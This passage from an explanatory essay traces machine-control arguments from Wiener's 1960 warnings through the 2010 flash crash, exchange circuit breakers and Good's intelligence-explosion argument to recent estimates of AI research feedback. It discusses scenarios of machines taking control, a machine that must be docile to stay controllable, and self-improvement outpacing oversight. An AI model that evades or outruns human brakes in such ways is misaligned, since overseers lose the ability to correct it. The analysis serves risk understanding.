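| Mirror bacterium (hypothetical) | Usable nutrients, and perhaps difficulty in infecting hosts | Funders, laboratories and governments, before anyone makes it; afterwards possibly nobody |

Physical limits on growth do not necessarily stop a self-copying machine before it does harm. Grey goo could stay within all of Freitas's limits and still consume everything in 20 months. The worm would eventually have run out of computers to overload, but too late for the people who needed theirs on 3 November.

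How quickly people can stop a replicator depends largely on whether they control the resources it needs. The owner of a tabletop factory can stop supplying its chemicals, while nobody can withhold soil or sunlight from a replicator that lives outdoors. Morris's worm ran on computers without their owners' permission, but the owners could still switch the machines off.

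## Machines that act faster than their supervisors

Morris wrote his worm but could not stop it once it was spreading. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, had described this kind of failure 28 years earlier. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) argued that people can lose control of a machine they can understand, because they work out what it is doing too late to step in.

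### Too late to turn it off

Wiener thought many people were wrong to laugh at Butler's predictions. They believed that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in, and concluded that they could always interrupt a machine or change its instructions. But the machines of Butler's day supplied only power, while those of 1960 also did a certain amount of thinking and communicating.

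One of Wiener's examples was an IBM program that played draughts. It scored each possible move by adding up several factors, such as the number of pieces gained or lost, and gave each factor a weight. From time to time it went back over past games and changed the weights to match the play that had led to wins. After 10 to 20 hours it could beat the person who had programmed it, although it was still clumsy at finishing games. Wiener concluded that it was no longer under its maker's "completely effective control".

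Norbert Wiener accepted that people might eventually be able to understand everything a machine does. But working it out could take longer than the machine needs to finish the job, just as a car may hit a wall before the driver can react and brake. This can happen even when the machine is no cleverer than its supervisor, as long as it is faster.

A supervisor with a working off switch also needs to know when to use it. Wiener compared the supervisor to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves may work perfectly but who falls over because he can no longer sense the position of his body. Wiener also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt with a warehouse full of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. A bottle factory is slow by a computer's standards, but the bottles still pile up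 faster than news of the unsold stock reaches the owner.

Wiener used the sorcerer's apprentice to make the same point about time. If the boy had needed to look up the spell for stopping the broom in his master's books, he might have drowned before he found it. Wiener used W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw" to show that a wish can be granted exactly as stated and still leave out nearly everything the person cares about. A man receives a talisman that grants three wishes and asks it for £200. Soon an official arrives from the factory where his son works. The machinery has killed the son, and the company is offering £200 as consolation.

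Wiener worried about machines that had a badly stated purpose and acted too fast for their supervisors to correct them. Either fault alone does less harm, because people who can step in at once can correct a bad purpose, and they have less need to step in if the purpose is right. If people can't interfere once they have started a machine, he wrote, they had better be sure that its purpose is what they really want and not "merely a colorful imitation of it". His worst case was a learning machine that decided when to launch weapons. Nobody could train it on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the scoring in those games differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win by the games' rules and still destroy the country.

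### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's draughts program, answered in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote in the central passage, which is quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intention it seems to have is either the programmer's own or derived from it by rules the programmer has specified. About twenty years later, Samuel commented on an earlier paper of Wiener's in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*. He considered that paper level-headed, but still wrote of Wiener's "later obsession with the dangers of automation".

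Samuel was right that a machine's behaviour comes from instructions somebody chose, so when a machine does harm, reading those instructions is more useful than looking for malice. But Wiener's argument does not depend on the machine having a will. The enchanted broom has no will, and it floods the house because the apprentice told it to fetch water.

The phrase "put in" is also ambiguous. Samuel gave his program the rules for changing its weights, but he did not choose the resulting weights and had to run the program to find them out. A programmer can be the source of everything a machine does without knowing what it will do next. Samuel's reply therefore bears more on who is responsible for a machine's actions than on whether anyone can control them.

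He also wrote of "the human programmer", in the singular. But on a stock exchange, programs from many firms interact, and nobody writes the instructions for the whole system.

### Thirteen minutes on 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, fifty years to the day after Wiener's article, American share prices collapsed and recovered in little more than half an hour. The Dow Jones index of large companies fell by nearly 1,000 points and about $1 trillion of market value briefly disappeared, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees trading in shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) investigated, and their staffs released a joint report on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Most of the figures below come from the edited summary in MarketWatch's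 *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), and all times are US Eastern.

The trouble started with the E-Mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. One contract was worth roughly $55,000. Prices had been falling all day because of the Greek debt crisis, and by 14:30 standing offers to buy E-Minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

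At 14:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Its program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. In an earlier sale of this size, the company had used human traders along with programs that took account of price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours, compared with about 20 minutes this time. The regulators did not name the company, but many people blamed Waddell & Reed, which said it had not intentionally disrupted the markets.

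High-frequency traders probably bought many of the first contracts. These firms use computers to trade within thousandths of a second and try not to hold large positions for long. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, uses records of every E-Mini trade on that day and the three days before. It classes 16 accounts as high-frequency traders, which together never held more than about 4,000 contracts. They had built up about 3,300 by 14:41. Over the next four minutes they sold about 2,000, and the price fell by about 3 per cent.

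The fast firms' trading raised the volume, which made the fund's program sell faster. The economist Donald Marron pointed out this loop in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010). On its own, the loop is weak. If the program sells 100 contracts, the volume rises by 100 and the program sells 9 more in the next minute, a loop gain of 0.09. For the gain to reach 1, those 100 contracts would have to trigger about 1,000 more contracts of trading among other people within the minute.

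The fast firms were now buying from and selling to each other. In the 14 seconds from 14:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all E-Mini trading, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. The regulators compared this to a game of hot potato. It is not clear whether it pushed the gain above 1, but the program was certainly responding to firms passing contracts around as if they were a crowd of buyers.

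The falling price created another feedback loop, because buyers withdrew as it fell and the next sale then pushed it down further. Offers to buy were soon down to $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7 per cent in 15 seconds. That was a rate of nearly 7 per cent a minute, compared with about 0.75 per cent a minute from 14:41 until then.

At 14:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. The price had reached 1,056, its low for the day. After trading resumed, the price steadied and then climbed, and by 15:08 it was nearly back to where it had been before the fall.

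### Why five seconds were enough

Many investors leave a "stop order" with an exchange, an instruction to sell if the price falls to a certain level. In a falling market these orders can form a chain, since each sale may push the price down to the level that triggers the next. Kirilenko and colleagues describe how the exchange guarded against this. If a chain of stop orders was about to move the E-Mini by more than six index points, or a little over half a per cent, the exchange's computer stopped matching buyers with sellers for five seconds. People and programs could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. An auction like the one that opens each day then set a new price.

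Five seconds is a long time for firms that trade in thousandths of a second. During the pause, they could not pass contracts around, and no sale could push the price lower. But the pause was too short for most people to understand a crash, and it had little effect on the program selling for the fund. The program based its target on the previous minute's volume, so five seconds without trading would have lowered the target by only about a twelfth if volume had otherwise been steady.

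The program sold faster after the pause. It had sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause, or some 2,700 a minute. It sold the other 40,000 by about 14:51, at well over 6,000 a minute, while the price was rising. The market recovered because buyers returned, and the pause gave their orders time to collect before the auction.

Prices could recover partly because nothing had happened since 14:41 to make American companies worth 5 per cent less. People were willing to buy at higher prices once they had a moment to place their orders. A pause would not have restored prices after the outbreak of a war. We can't be sure from one crash that the pause ended the fall, because prices might have turned at that moment anyway, but the timing matches to the second. In slides presented that month, the SEC (2010) already listed the rebound as beginning with the pause.

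The pause covered only futures, and the market for individual shares got worse after it. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell shares had their own automatic pauses, which switched off their trading programs after a steep price move so that staff could check what was going on. Each pause was sensible for the firm, but together the pauses removed many of the buyers. Some firms went back to trading by hand and could follow only a few shares, because trading volume had risen nearly tenfold.

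For some shares the only offers left were "stub quotes", absurd prices that dealers post to satisfy a rule requiring them always to quote a price. Shares in the consulting company Accenture fell from about $40 to a penny in minutes, according to Fortune's *SEC administers a flash crash antidote* (2010). Financial Planning's *Schapiro* places all of Accenture's one-cent trades within ten seconds. Other shares sold for as much as $100,000. Most prices were sensible again by about 15:00, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 14:40 levels.

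The exchange's pause cut the loop gain to zero because it stopped buyers and sellers at the same moment. When a firm paused on its own, it raised the gain by withdrawing its offers to buy while everyone else kept selling.

### Price limits since the crash

On 10 June 2010 the SEC approved a rule requiring every American exchange to pause trading in an S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. SEC chair Mary Schapiro stressed that all markets would now pause together. Most commenters supported the plan, though the SEC (2010) recorded one objection, from the trading firm Knight, that "unencumbered market forces" were preferable wherever possible.

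This brake acted only after the price had moved by 10 per cent. From 2013 the exchanges phased in another, called "limit up/limit down", which the regulators had been considering since the crash. Under it, exchanges refuse any trade outside a band around the average price of the last five minutes. For the most heavily traded shares, the band is 5 per cent either way during most of the day. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. These rules prevent a share such as Accenture from trading at $40 and then at a cent a few minutes later.

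The new rules had a hard test on 24 August 2015. Before the stock market opened, the E-Mini fell to its limit of 5 per cent below the previous close, and the exchange paused trading in it from 9:25 to 9:30, according to Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* counts 1,278 trading halts that day, 1,058 of them in exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a share themselves. Traders value such a fund from the prices of the shares inside it, but many of those shares were not trading that morning, and the prices of some funds plunged. A financial adviser who had left orders to sell if he lost 15 per cent had lost 30 per cent by the time he sold.

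Four fifths of the exchange-traded products did not halt that day, so the trouble was far from universal. But a price limit does not create buyers, and a halt in one market can leave people in another without the prices they depend on.

### The argument over who caused it

The regulators traced the crash to the fund's sale, but Pengelly's *Preventing a repeat of the flash crash* found that some people in the markets rejected this explanation. The trader Joe Saluzzi had already told Euromoney's *Markets* that there was "nothing particular about that day" and that the structure of the market was at fault. Nanex, a company that sells market data, argued that the fund's program never placed orders that would execute at once. If so, the program only waited for buyers and did not chase the price down. But a study by Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, cited by Kirilenko and colleagues, found that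 half of the orders in the sale were market orders, which do execute at once.

The regulators' figures can be used to argue for or against blaming the fund's sale for the crash. Between 14:32 and 14:45, investors who were building up or running down large positions sold about 80,000 contracts and bought about 50,000. The fund alone sold 35,000, so without it, and with everything else unchanged, these investors' sales would not have exceeded their purchases. But some of the buyers presumably bought only because the price had dropped, so purchases would have been lower too. Investors had also made two single-day sales at least as large in the previous twelve months without causing a similar crash. The sale most likely did so much damage because buyers were already scarce and the selling program ignored the price.

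Kirilenko and colleagues changed how they described the fast traders over successive versions of their paper. The 2011 version concluded that these firms did not trigger the crash but made it worse. The 2014 version made a similar claim and added that the firms had contributed by trading ahead of slower participants. The main finding of the final version is that the firms' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell. These statements are compatible. The firms tended to sell in the same second as prices dropped, on calm days as well as on 6 May, and this habit can deepen a crash even if it does little harm in a calm market. The firms also could not have absorbed the fund's sale, because the gap of 30,000 contracts was more than seven times the most they ever held.

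In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, American prosecutors brought 22 charges, including fraud and market manipulation, against Navinder Sarao, as Encyclopedia.pub recounts. Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, had placed large sell orders that he meant to cancel, which made it look as if more people wanted to sell than really did. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders, but how much they contributed to the crash is still disputed.

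### How fast the brake has to be

The fund's program fits Wiener's description of a colourful imitation. The company presumably wanted to sell without driving the price down too far, and it told the program to follow the volume. High volume is usually a fair sign of plenty of buyers, but on 6 May it was misleading. Samuel's description also fits, because the program had no will and followed its instructions exactly.

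The case fits Wiener's point about time less well. Thirteen minutes passed between the start of the sale and the lowest price, long enough for someone at the company to cancel the order. But that person would have needed to know that much of the volume came from firms passing contracts back and forth. The regulators, who had all the records, took almost five months to explain this. For most of those 13 minutes, the people involved were like Wiener's patient with ataxia, able to act but without the information they needed.

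In the last 15 seconds, even someone with good information would have reacted too late. If someone had noticed the danger at 14:45:13 and taken a minute to decide what to do, the price would have dropped by nearly 7 per cent at the rate it was then falling. To stop a runaway process, somebody or something has to detect the problem and decide to use the brake, and the brake then has to take effect. The control rods at Chernobyl took effect too slowly. The exchange could stop the E-Mini almost instantly because its managers had decided in advance what size of price movement would trigger a pause.

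| Loop | Time for one round | Brake | Time until it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast firms trading with each other | Thousandths of a second | The exchange's automatic pause | At once |
| The fund's program following volume | One minute | Someone at the fund cancels the sale | Nobody did |
| Shares losing their buyers | Probably seconds | Staff at each firm check their systems and resume trading | About 15 minutes |
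| Wiener's bottle factory | Perhaps a day | The owner finds out about the unsold bottles | More than six months |

The bottle factory has the slowest loop in the table and still bankrupts its owner, so even a slow machine is unsafe if its supervisor learns what it is doing more slowly than it acts. The owner could avoid bankruptcy by counting his stock every week, without needing a faster switch. The fund could instead have slowed the loop by spreading its sale over five hours, as it had done before.

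Wiener concluded that people who cannot intervene once a machine is running must give it the right purpose beforehand. The crash suggests that an automatic stop set beforehand can sometimes work instead. Nobody corrected the fund's program on 6 May, and no single firm could have corrected everyone else's. The exchange's computer interrupted the fall using only a price and a limit, without any explanation of the cause.

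But this works only where stopping does little harm and the machine's damage can be undone. An exchange loses almost nothing by stopping for five seconds, and it can cancel bad trades in the evening. Wiener's weapons are different because a missile strike cannot be undone.

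## The argument for an intelligence explosion

Whereas Wiener's machines got ahead of their supervisors by being fast, the British mathematicians Alan Turing and Irving John Good considered machines that would do so by being more intelligent. Good saw that such machines could use their intelligence to build better ones.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

In 1951, a year after comparing minds with atomic piles, Turing gave two talks on where thinking machines might lead. In one he predicted that they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control," he said, as Butler had described in *Erewhon*. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes this passage in a timeline of early arguments. In the other talk Turing suggested that people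 might keep machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but said that even then humans would, as a species, "feel greatly humbled" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*).

Good had worked with Turing on German naval ciphers during the war. In 1959 he wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work "designing an even better machine", and he gave the full argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It takes up one short passage of a paper more than fifty pages long. Most of the rest is about how brains might store meaning, since Good thought that designers would first need to understand more about human thought. In numbered steps, the argument is:

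1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. Those machines could do the same in their turn.
5. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
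6. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good left the fourth step unstated. The argument falls short of the "simple and elegant proof" that an extract from James Barrat's book on AI, published by Gizmodo, calls it. The third step follows almost from the definition, but the fifth also requires each machine to find a large enough improvement, soon enough, for progress to speed up. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10 per cent better, which designs one that is 5 per cent better, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine builds a better one, but even if the series never ends, the total improvement is only about 21 per cent.

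Good also compared his machine with individual people, but producing a new computer takes factories and thousands of engineers. A machine that outdid each engineer separately might still do less than all of them together.

People often quote the sixth step without the proviso that the machine be docile, as the New Statesman (2023) did, which makes it read as an unconditional promise. Good was hopeful in 1965, and his paper begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." In a 1998 autobiographical note, he wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction". He thought international competition would keep people from preventing a machine takeover, and he compared humans to lemmings. His argument for the explosion had not changed, but he no longer believed that anyone would wait until the machine was docile.

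### How "singularity" came to mean superhuman machines

History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* credits Good's paper with the idea behind the "technological singularity", but the word is older. In a 1958 tribute to von Neumann, his friend the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" after which human affairs could not continue as we know them. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a formula stops giving a finite answer, as 1/*x* does when *x* is zero.

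The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the word "singularity" its present meaning. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) thought that von Neumann had still been "thinking of normal progress". Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and thought that without it people would get more technology than they could ever properly absorb. He said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

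Vinge's version of the singularity does not require anything to become infinite. Superhuman machines would count as a singularity even if people built them through slow, steady work, with no feedback. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who did most to popularize the word, thought an actual infinity unlikely. He preferred a curve on which the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially, which is extremely steep but has a finite value on every date.

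### One project or the whole economy?

In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about the intelligence explosion on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias. Both expected AI to bring explosive growth, but they disagreed about where it would happen.

Yudkowsky thought a single project might improve its AI so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world, perhaps within weeks. He believed that intelligence rests on a few deep principles, and pointed out that fairly small differences between human and chimpanzee brains had given humans enormous advantages. A team that found the right principles could therefore make great progress without outside help.

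Hanson thought that intelligence consists mostly of many small tools and pieces of knowledge. No team could produce them all, so firms would trade them and copy them from each other, and a leader would find it hard to pull far ahead. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years while people hunted, every 1,000 years or so once they farmed, and every 15 years with industry. Another jump of that kind might shorten the doubling time to a few weeks or months, but the whole economy would share in the growth.

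In the example of the two laboratories that read each other's papers, Hanson expected the loop gain to pass 1 only when everyone's work is counted, while Yudkowsky expected one laboratory to pass it alone. Later AI systems gave each of them some support. Language models need vast amounts of text and money, which fits Hanson's view. But OpenAI made GPT-3 mainly by scaling up its predecessor, and it could write code, translate and compose poetry. Getting so many skills from one general method is closer to what Yudkowsky expected.

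Whether an intelligence explosion happens inside one company or across the economy affects who could stop it. One company can switch off its own project, though people outside might not know that it should. An explosion across the economy would be easier to see but much harder to halt, because many firms and governments would have to agree. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops with this in mind, according to whether AI improves software, chip designs or chip production. Improving software requires no new factories, so that loop could concentrate power among very few people.

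### Bostrom's ratio

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the question of speed into a short formula in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If both double, the system improves at the same speed. If recalcitrance stays constant while optimization power rises in proportion to the system's own intelligence, that intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls at the same time, growth is even faster.

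Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the point at which a system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. This is a weaker threshold than Good's argument requires, because a system past it could still improve more slowly every year.

The formula is useful for sorting arguments, but nobody could measure either quantity. After any period of progress, one could always explain its speed by saying that recalcitrance must have been low or high.

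### When AI does the research

Since 2025 several researchers have used a version with terms that people can try to estimate. It starts from a model of economic growth by the economist Charles Jones (1995). Let *S* be the efficiency of AI software and *L* the amount of research labour. Then

d*S*/d*t* = constant × *L*^λ × *S*^(1 − β)

Here λ (lambda) measures the return to added effort. Twice as many researchers usually make less than twice as much progress, because they duplicate some of each other's work. At λ = 0.7, doubling their number makes progress about 1.6 times as fast. The other exponent, β (beta), measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, each doubling of software efficiency halves the percentage by which the same researchers can improve it in a year.

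The loop closes once AI does the research. On a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* rises in proportion to *S*. Putting *S* in place of *L*, and dividing by *S* to get a percentage rate, gives

growth rate of *S* = constant × *S*^(λ − β)

In Bostrom's terms, optimization power is now *S*^λ and recalcitrance is *S*^(β − 1).

Growth speeds up as software improves if λ is larger than β. Researchers usually express this condition as *r* > 1, where *r* = λ/β is the returns to research, or the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Cunningham and colleagues use this test. If *r* is below 1, growth slows.

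Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling takes six months. With λ = 1.2, the growth rate is proportional to *S*^0.2. Each doubling of *S* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long. The doubling times are 6 months, 5.2, 4.5 and so on, and the infinite series sums to 6 ÷ (1 − 0.87), or about 46 months. With λ = 0.7, each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the one before.

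| Months until software has doubled | λ = 1.2 (*r* = 1.2) | λ = 1 (*r* = 1) | λ = 0.7 (*r* = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Twice | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| 5 times (32-fold) | 23 | 30 | 47 |
| 10 times (about a thousandfold) | 35 | 60 | 182 |
| 20 times (about a millionfold) | 43 | 120 | 1,635 |

After two doublings, the explosion is only about two months ahead of the fizzle. Telling them apart at that stage would require measuring software efficiency far more precisely than anyone can.

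A λ of 1.2 is only an illustration. It would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.3 times as fast, and Jones's model doesn't allow λ above 1. The same *r* can also come from λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, but each doubling then takes 0.93 times as long as the last, and all the doublings together take about 90 months. So *r* determines whether growth accelerates but is little help in predicting how soon.

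### Why software does not become infinite

In the λ = 1.2 case, the 39th doubling takes less than a day, and infinitely many more follow within about a week. No company could design, train and test a new AI system every few hours, let alone every few milliseconds. The formula doesn't include this limit because it treats improvement as continuous.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published in August 2026 by Toby Ord of Oxford University, replaces the continuous formula with separate rounds. If each round has a minimum length, only a finite number fit into any period, and since each adds a finite amount, the total stays finite. Suppose an AI system's ability rises in each round by the square of its current level, as in von Foerster's equation. Starting from 2, it goes to 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than three million. This growth is faster than any exponential, but at one round a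 year it never reaches infinity.

For ability to become infinite in a finite time, the rounds of improvement must shrink towards zero fast enough that their total length is finite. The American computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. If AIs took over the work of making computers faster, each doubling of computer speed would double their own speed too. The first doubling might take two years, the next one year, then six months, and the whole series would take four years. Rounds that last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink too slowly, because their sum grows without limit. Ord shows that with rounds like these, ability never becomes infinite in a finite time, even if it grows enormously in every round.

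He doubts that rounds can shrink nearly that far. An AI system can rewrite the program that gives it tools and instructions in seconds. But a better way to do the main part of its training takes months to develop, and a successor to today's chip-printing machines takes decades. He thinks it quite plausible that progress would speed up as AI shortened the rounds, settle into much faster exponential growth once they could get no shorter, and eventually level off. This would still be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress.

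The model also leaves out how intelligent the AI is. *S* is the efficiency of software, so the explosion is in the amount of AI labour. Ord treats this as something like a lower bound, since AI researchers could work on making AI more intelligent as well as more efficient. But he also points out that unlimited labour might not be good at everything, particularly work where the answers are hard to check.

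### Forethought's estimates

Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) estimated *r* from past research done by people. It compared how often the computing power needed for a fixed result had halved with the growth of research effort.

The best data come from image recognition. The research organisation Epoch used the number of people publishing papers in the field as a stand-in for research effort and estimated *r* at 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates elsewhere were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data AI needs to learn by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve standard logic puzzles. Author counts are a crude measure, and only some of these fields resemble work on large language models. The figures cover efficiency and mostly leave out new abilities,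 so Eth and Davidson raised them somewhat and arrived at a best guess of roughly 1 to 4.

The supply of computing power was growing in all these fields. For a world in which AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, they cut the range to between 0.5 and 2, with the threshold well within it. They were reluctant to give a probability, but put the chance of a software intelligence explosion under those conditions at 30 to 60 per cent.

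Ord also cautions that measurements over a limited period cannot show whether growth will run to infinity, because that depends on the whole future course of the feedback. A monthly growth rate that rises from 10 per cent to 20 and then 30 looks like the start of hyperbolic growth, but if the rate keeps rising by ten points a month, growth never becomes hyperbolic.

An *r* below 1 would not make the period calm either. Eth and Davidson work through a case where AI takes over the research, the first doubling takes a month and *r* is 0.7. Software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year. (They have each doubling take 1.35 times as long as the last, where the example above has 1.23, because they ignore duplicated effort.)

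Most proposals for governing AI rely on controlling chips, for instance by tracking who owns them, but a software-only explosion could happen on chips that a company already has. Eth and Davidson propose that companies promise not to let AI accelerate software progress beyond some multiple of its recent pace, such as five times, without strict precautions. They also suggest that the public might slow progress by demanding restrictions whenever it became alarming and relaxing them when it slowed, as happened with COVID lockdowns.

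### Chips, experiments and training runs

Researchers find better software partly by running experiments, which require chips. If chips were the main reason for past progress, millions of AI researchers sharing a fixed supply of chips would spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and that small experiments can stand in for large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers could also plan experiments more carefully and stop the useless ones early. But Eth and Davidson concede that as systems improve, small experiments may become less informative about the best ones, and they lowered their estimate of *r* largely because of this objection.

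Training also takes time, often several months for the largest systems. This would delay an intelligence explosion but not prevent it, as long as training runs could keep getting shorter. For example, if the first run takes two months and each later one takes 0.9 times as long, any number of runs will fit into 20 months. Ord doubts that runs can keep getting shorter. Shortening them also uses up some of the efficiency gains that would otherwise go into better systems.

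Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, makes a more general objection, directed at Bostrom's "fast takeoff", which lasts minutes, hours or days. He says a cleverer researcher chooses better ideas to test but cannot make each test run faster. If half of all ideas are good, a researcher who always picks a good one is only 1.8 times as fast as one who recognises a good idea a tenth of the time and otherwise picks at random. If one in a hundred is good, the advantage is about ninefold, and it can never exceed tenfold. In his simulations, even a perfect chooser needed 902 units of time when tests were slow and physical, compared with 9.4 when they were quick and digital.

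The tenfold limit follows from his assumption that every test takes the same time whoever designs it, but clever researchers also design quicker tests. His objection is strong for drugs or new materials. He accepts that it is weaker for software, although a training run that lasts for months is still slow.

### Diminishing returns and Thorstad's critique

The oldest objection is that ideas get harder to find. The growth model already includes this effect, as β, so the disagreement is about how much harder they get. Eth and Davidson illustrate it with an imaginary AI system that writes one paper a month. After two months, its two papers have doubled its efficiency, so the same chips can run two copies. If the next doubling needs six papers, the two copies take three months, and progress slows. If it needs three papers, they take a month and a half, and progress speeds up even though this doubling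 also needs more papers than the first.

Returns must eventually fall to zero, because there is a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do. Eth and Davidson doubt that this limit is just above human ability. By a rough estimate, a human brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and age thirty, while in early 2025 companies were training their largest systems with nearly 10^26. If a person can learn so much with about a hundredth of the computation, it should be possible to train AI systems more efficiently. The comparison slightly overstates the brain's efficiency, because it leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped it.

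The philosopher David Thorstad argues more broadly in "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (2024) that sustained accelerating growth would be extraordinary, so anyone who predicts it needs very good evidence, and that Good and Bostrom supplied little. Bottlenecks are one of his reasons for doubt. If AI did 90 per cent of a research project instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the project would go only ten times faster. People would partly ease the bottleneck by moving to the tasks AI could not yet do. With 95 per cent of the tasks automated, the remaining 5 per cent could get 20 times as much human effort, though 20 people can't always do a job 20 times as fast as one person.

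Thorstad also argues that ability rises much more slowly than the resources behind it. In chess, for example, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in players' ratings. But chess ratings are logarithmic, and every 400 points multiply the odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so the same gains are exponential when measured in odds. Ord uses this example to show that "linear" and "exponential" mean little without an agreed unit of intelligence. Forethought's model partly avoids this problem because it measures software by how much research it can do.

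The difficulty with units is equally a problem for people who predict an explosion. These replies show that an explosion could get past each obstacle, but Thorstad's point about the burden of proof still stands. A chance of 30 to 60 per cent, based on a range of *r* that extends to both sides of the threshold, is much less certain than Good's "unquestionably".

### Sixty years without validation

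El Louadi (2025) argues in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that sixty years have produced "exactly zero instances" of the intelligence explosion Good described. He writes that attempts at self-improvement brought modest gains that levelled off after a cycle or two, and that human researchers conceived every major advance in AI design between 2023 and 2025. He concludes that people should lower their estimate of the danger.

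The past sixty years have not tested Good's argument, because it is about what would happen once an ultraintelligent machine existed, and none did. Fermi's pile likewise did not sustain a chain reaction in its first 56 layers. But Fermi had a number that fell towards zero as the pile approached the threshold, and Good offered no comparable measure. The fairest part of the complaint is that for decades nobody could have said what observation would count against the argument.

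El Louadi's own figures are less convincing. He reports that yearly spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion by 2025, while the yearly gain on a well-known multiple-choice exam for AI fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. But gains on any exam have to shrink as scores approach 100 per cent. He also argues that under Good's hypothesis each improvement should take less effort than the last. An explosion is still possible if each improvement takes more effort, as in the case where a second doubling needs three papers instead of two. It depends on whether the supply of AI researchers grows faster than the effort required.

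His observation that self-improvement levels off has better support. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews programs that criticise and revise their own work, and finds that most stop improving after a few rounds. Without an outside check, the programs often fail to correct their mistakes and sometimes make their answers worse. Even systems that rewrite their own code rely on tests that people have written. The paper hypothesises a threshold like von Neumann's critical size, which an AI system would pass when its description of itself was good enough to predict the effect of changing itself. It offers no scale for measuring this threshold.

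These experiments show that an AI system working on itself alone soon runs out of improvements. AI companies instead use their systems alongside human researchers, with large computing budgets and a constant supply of outside tests. When El Louadi wrote in November 2025, there were few measurements of how much that arrangement speeds up research.

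## How far AI speeds up AI research in 2026

On 5 November 2026, a year after El Louadi wrote, METR published a much fuller outside measurement. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its AI models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The company's own use of AI was probably the main reason. METR would have expected a smaller speedup, because returns to research diminish and progress had depended on ever more computing power.

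### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

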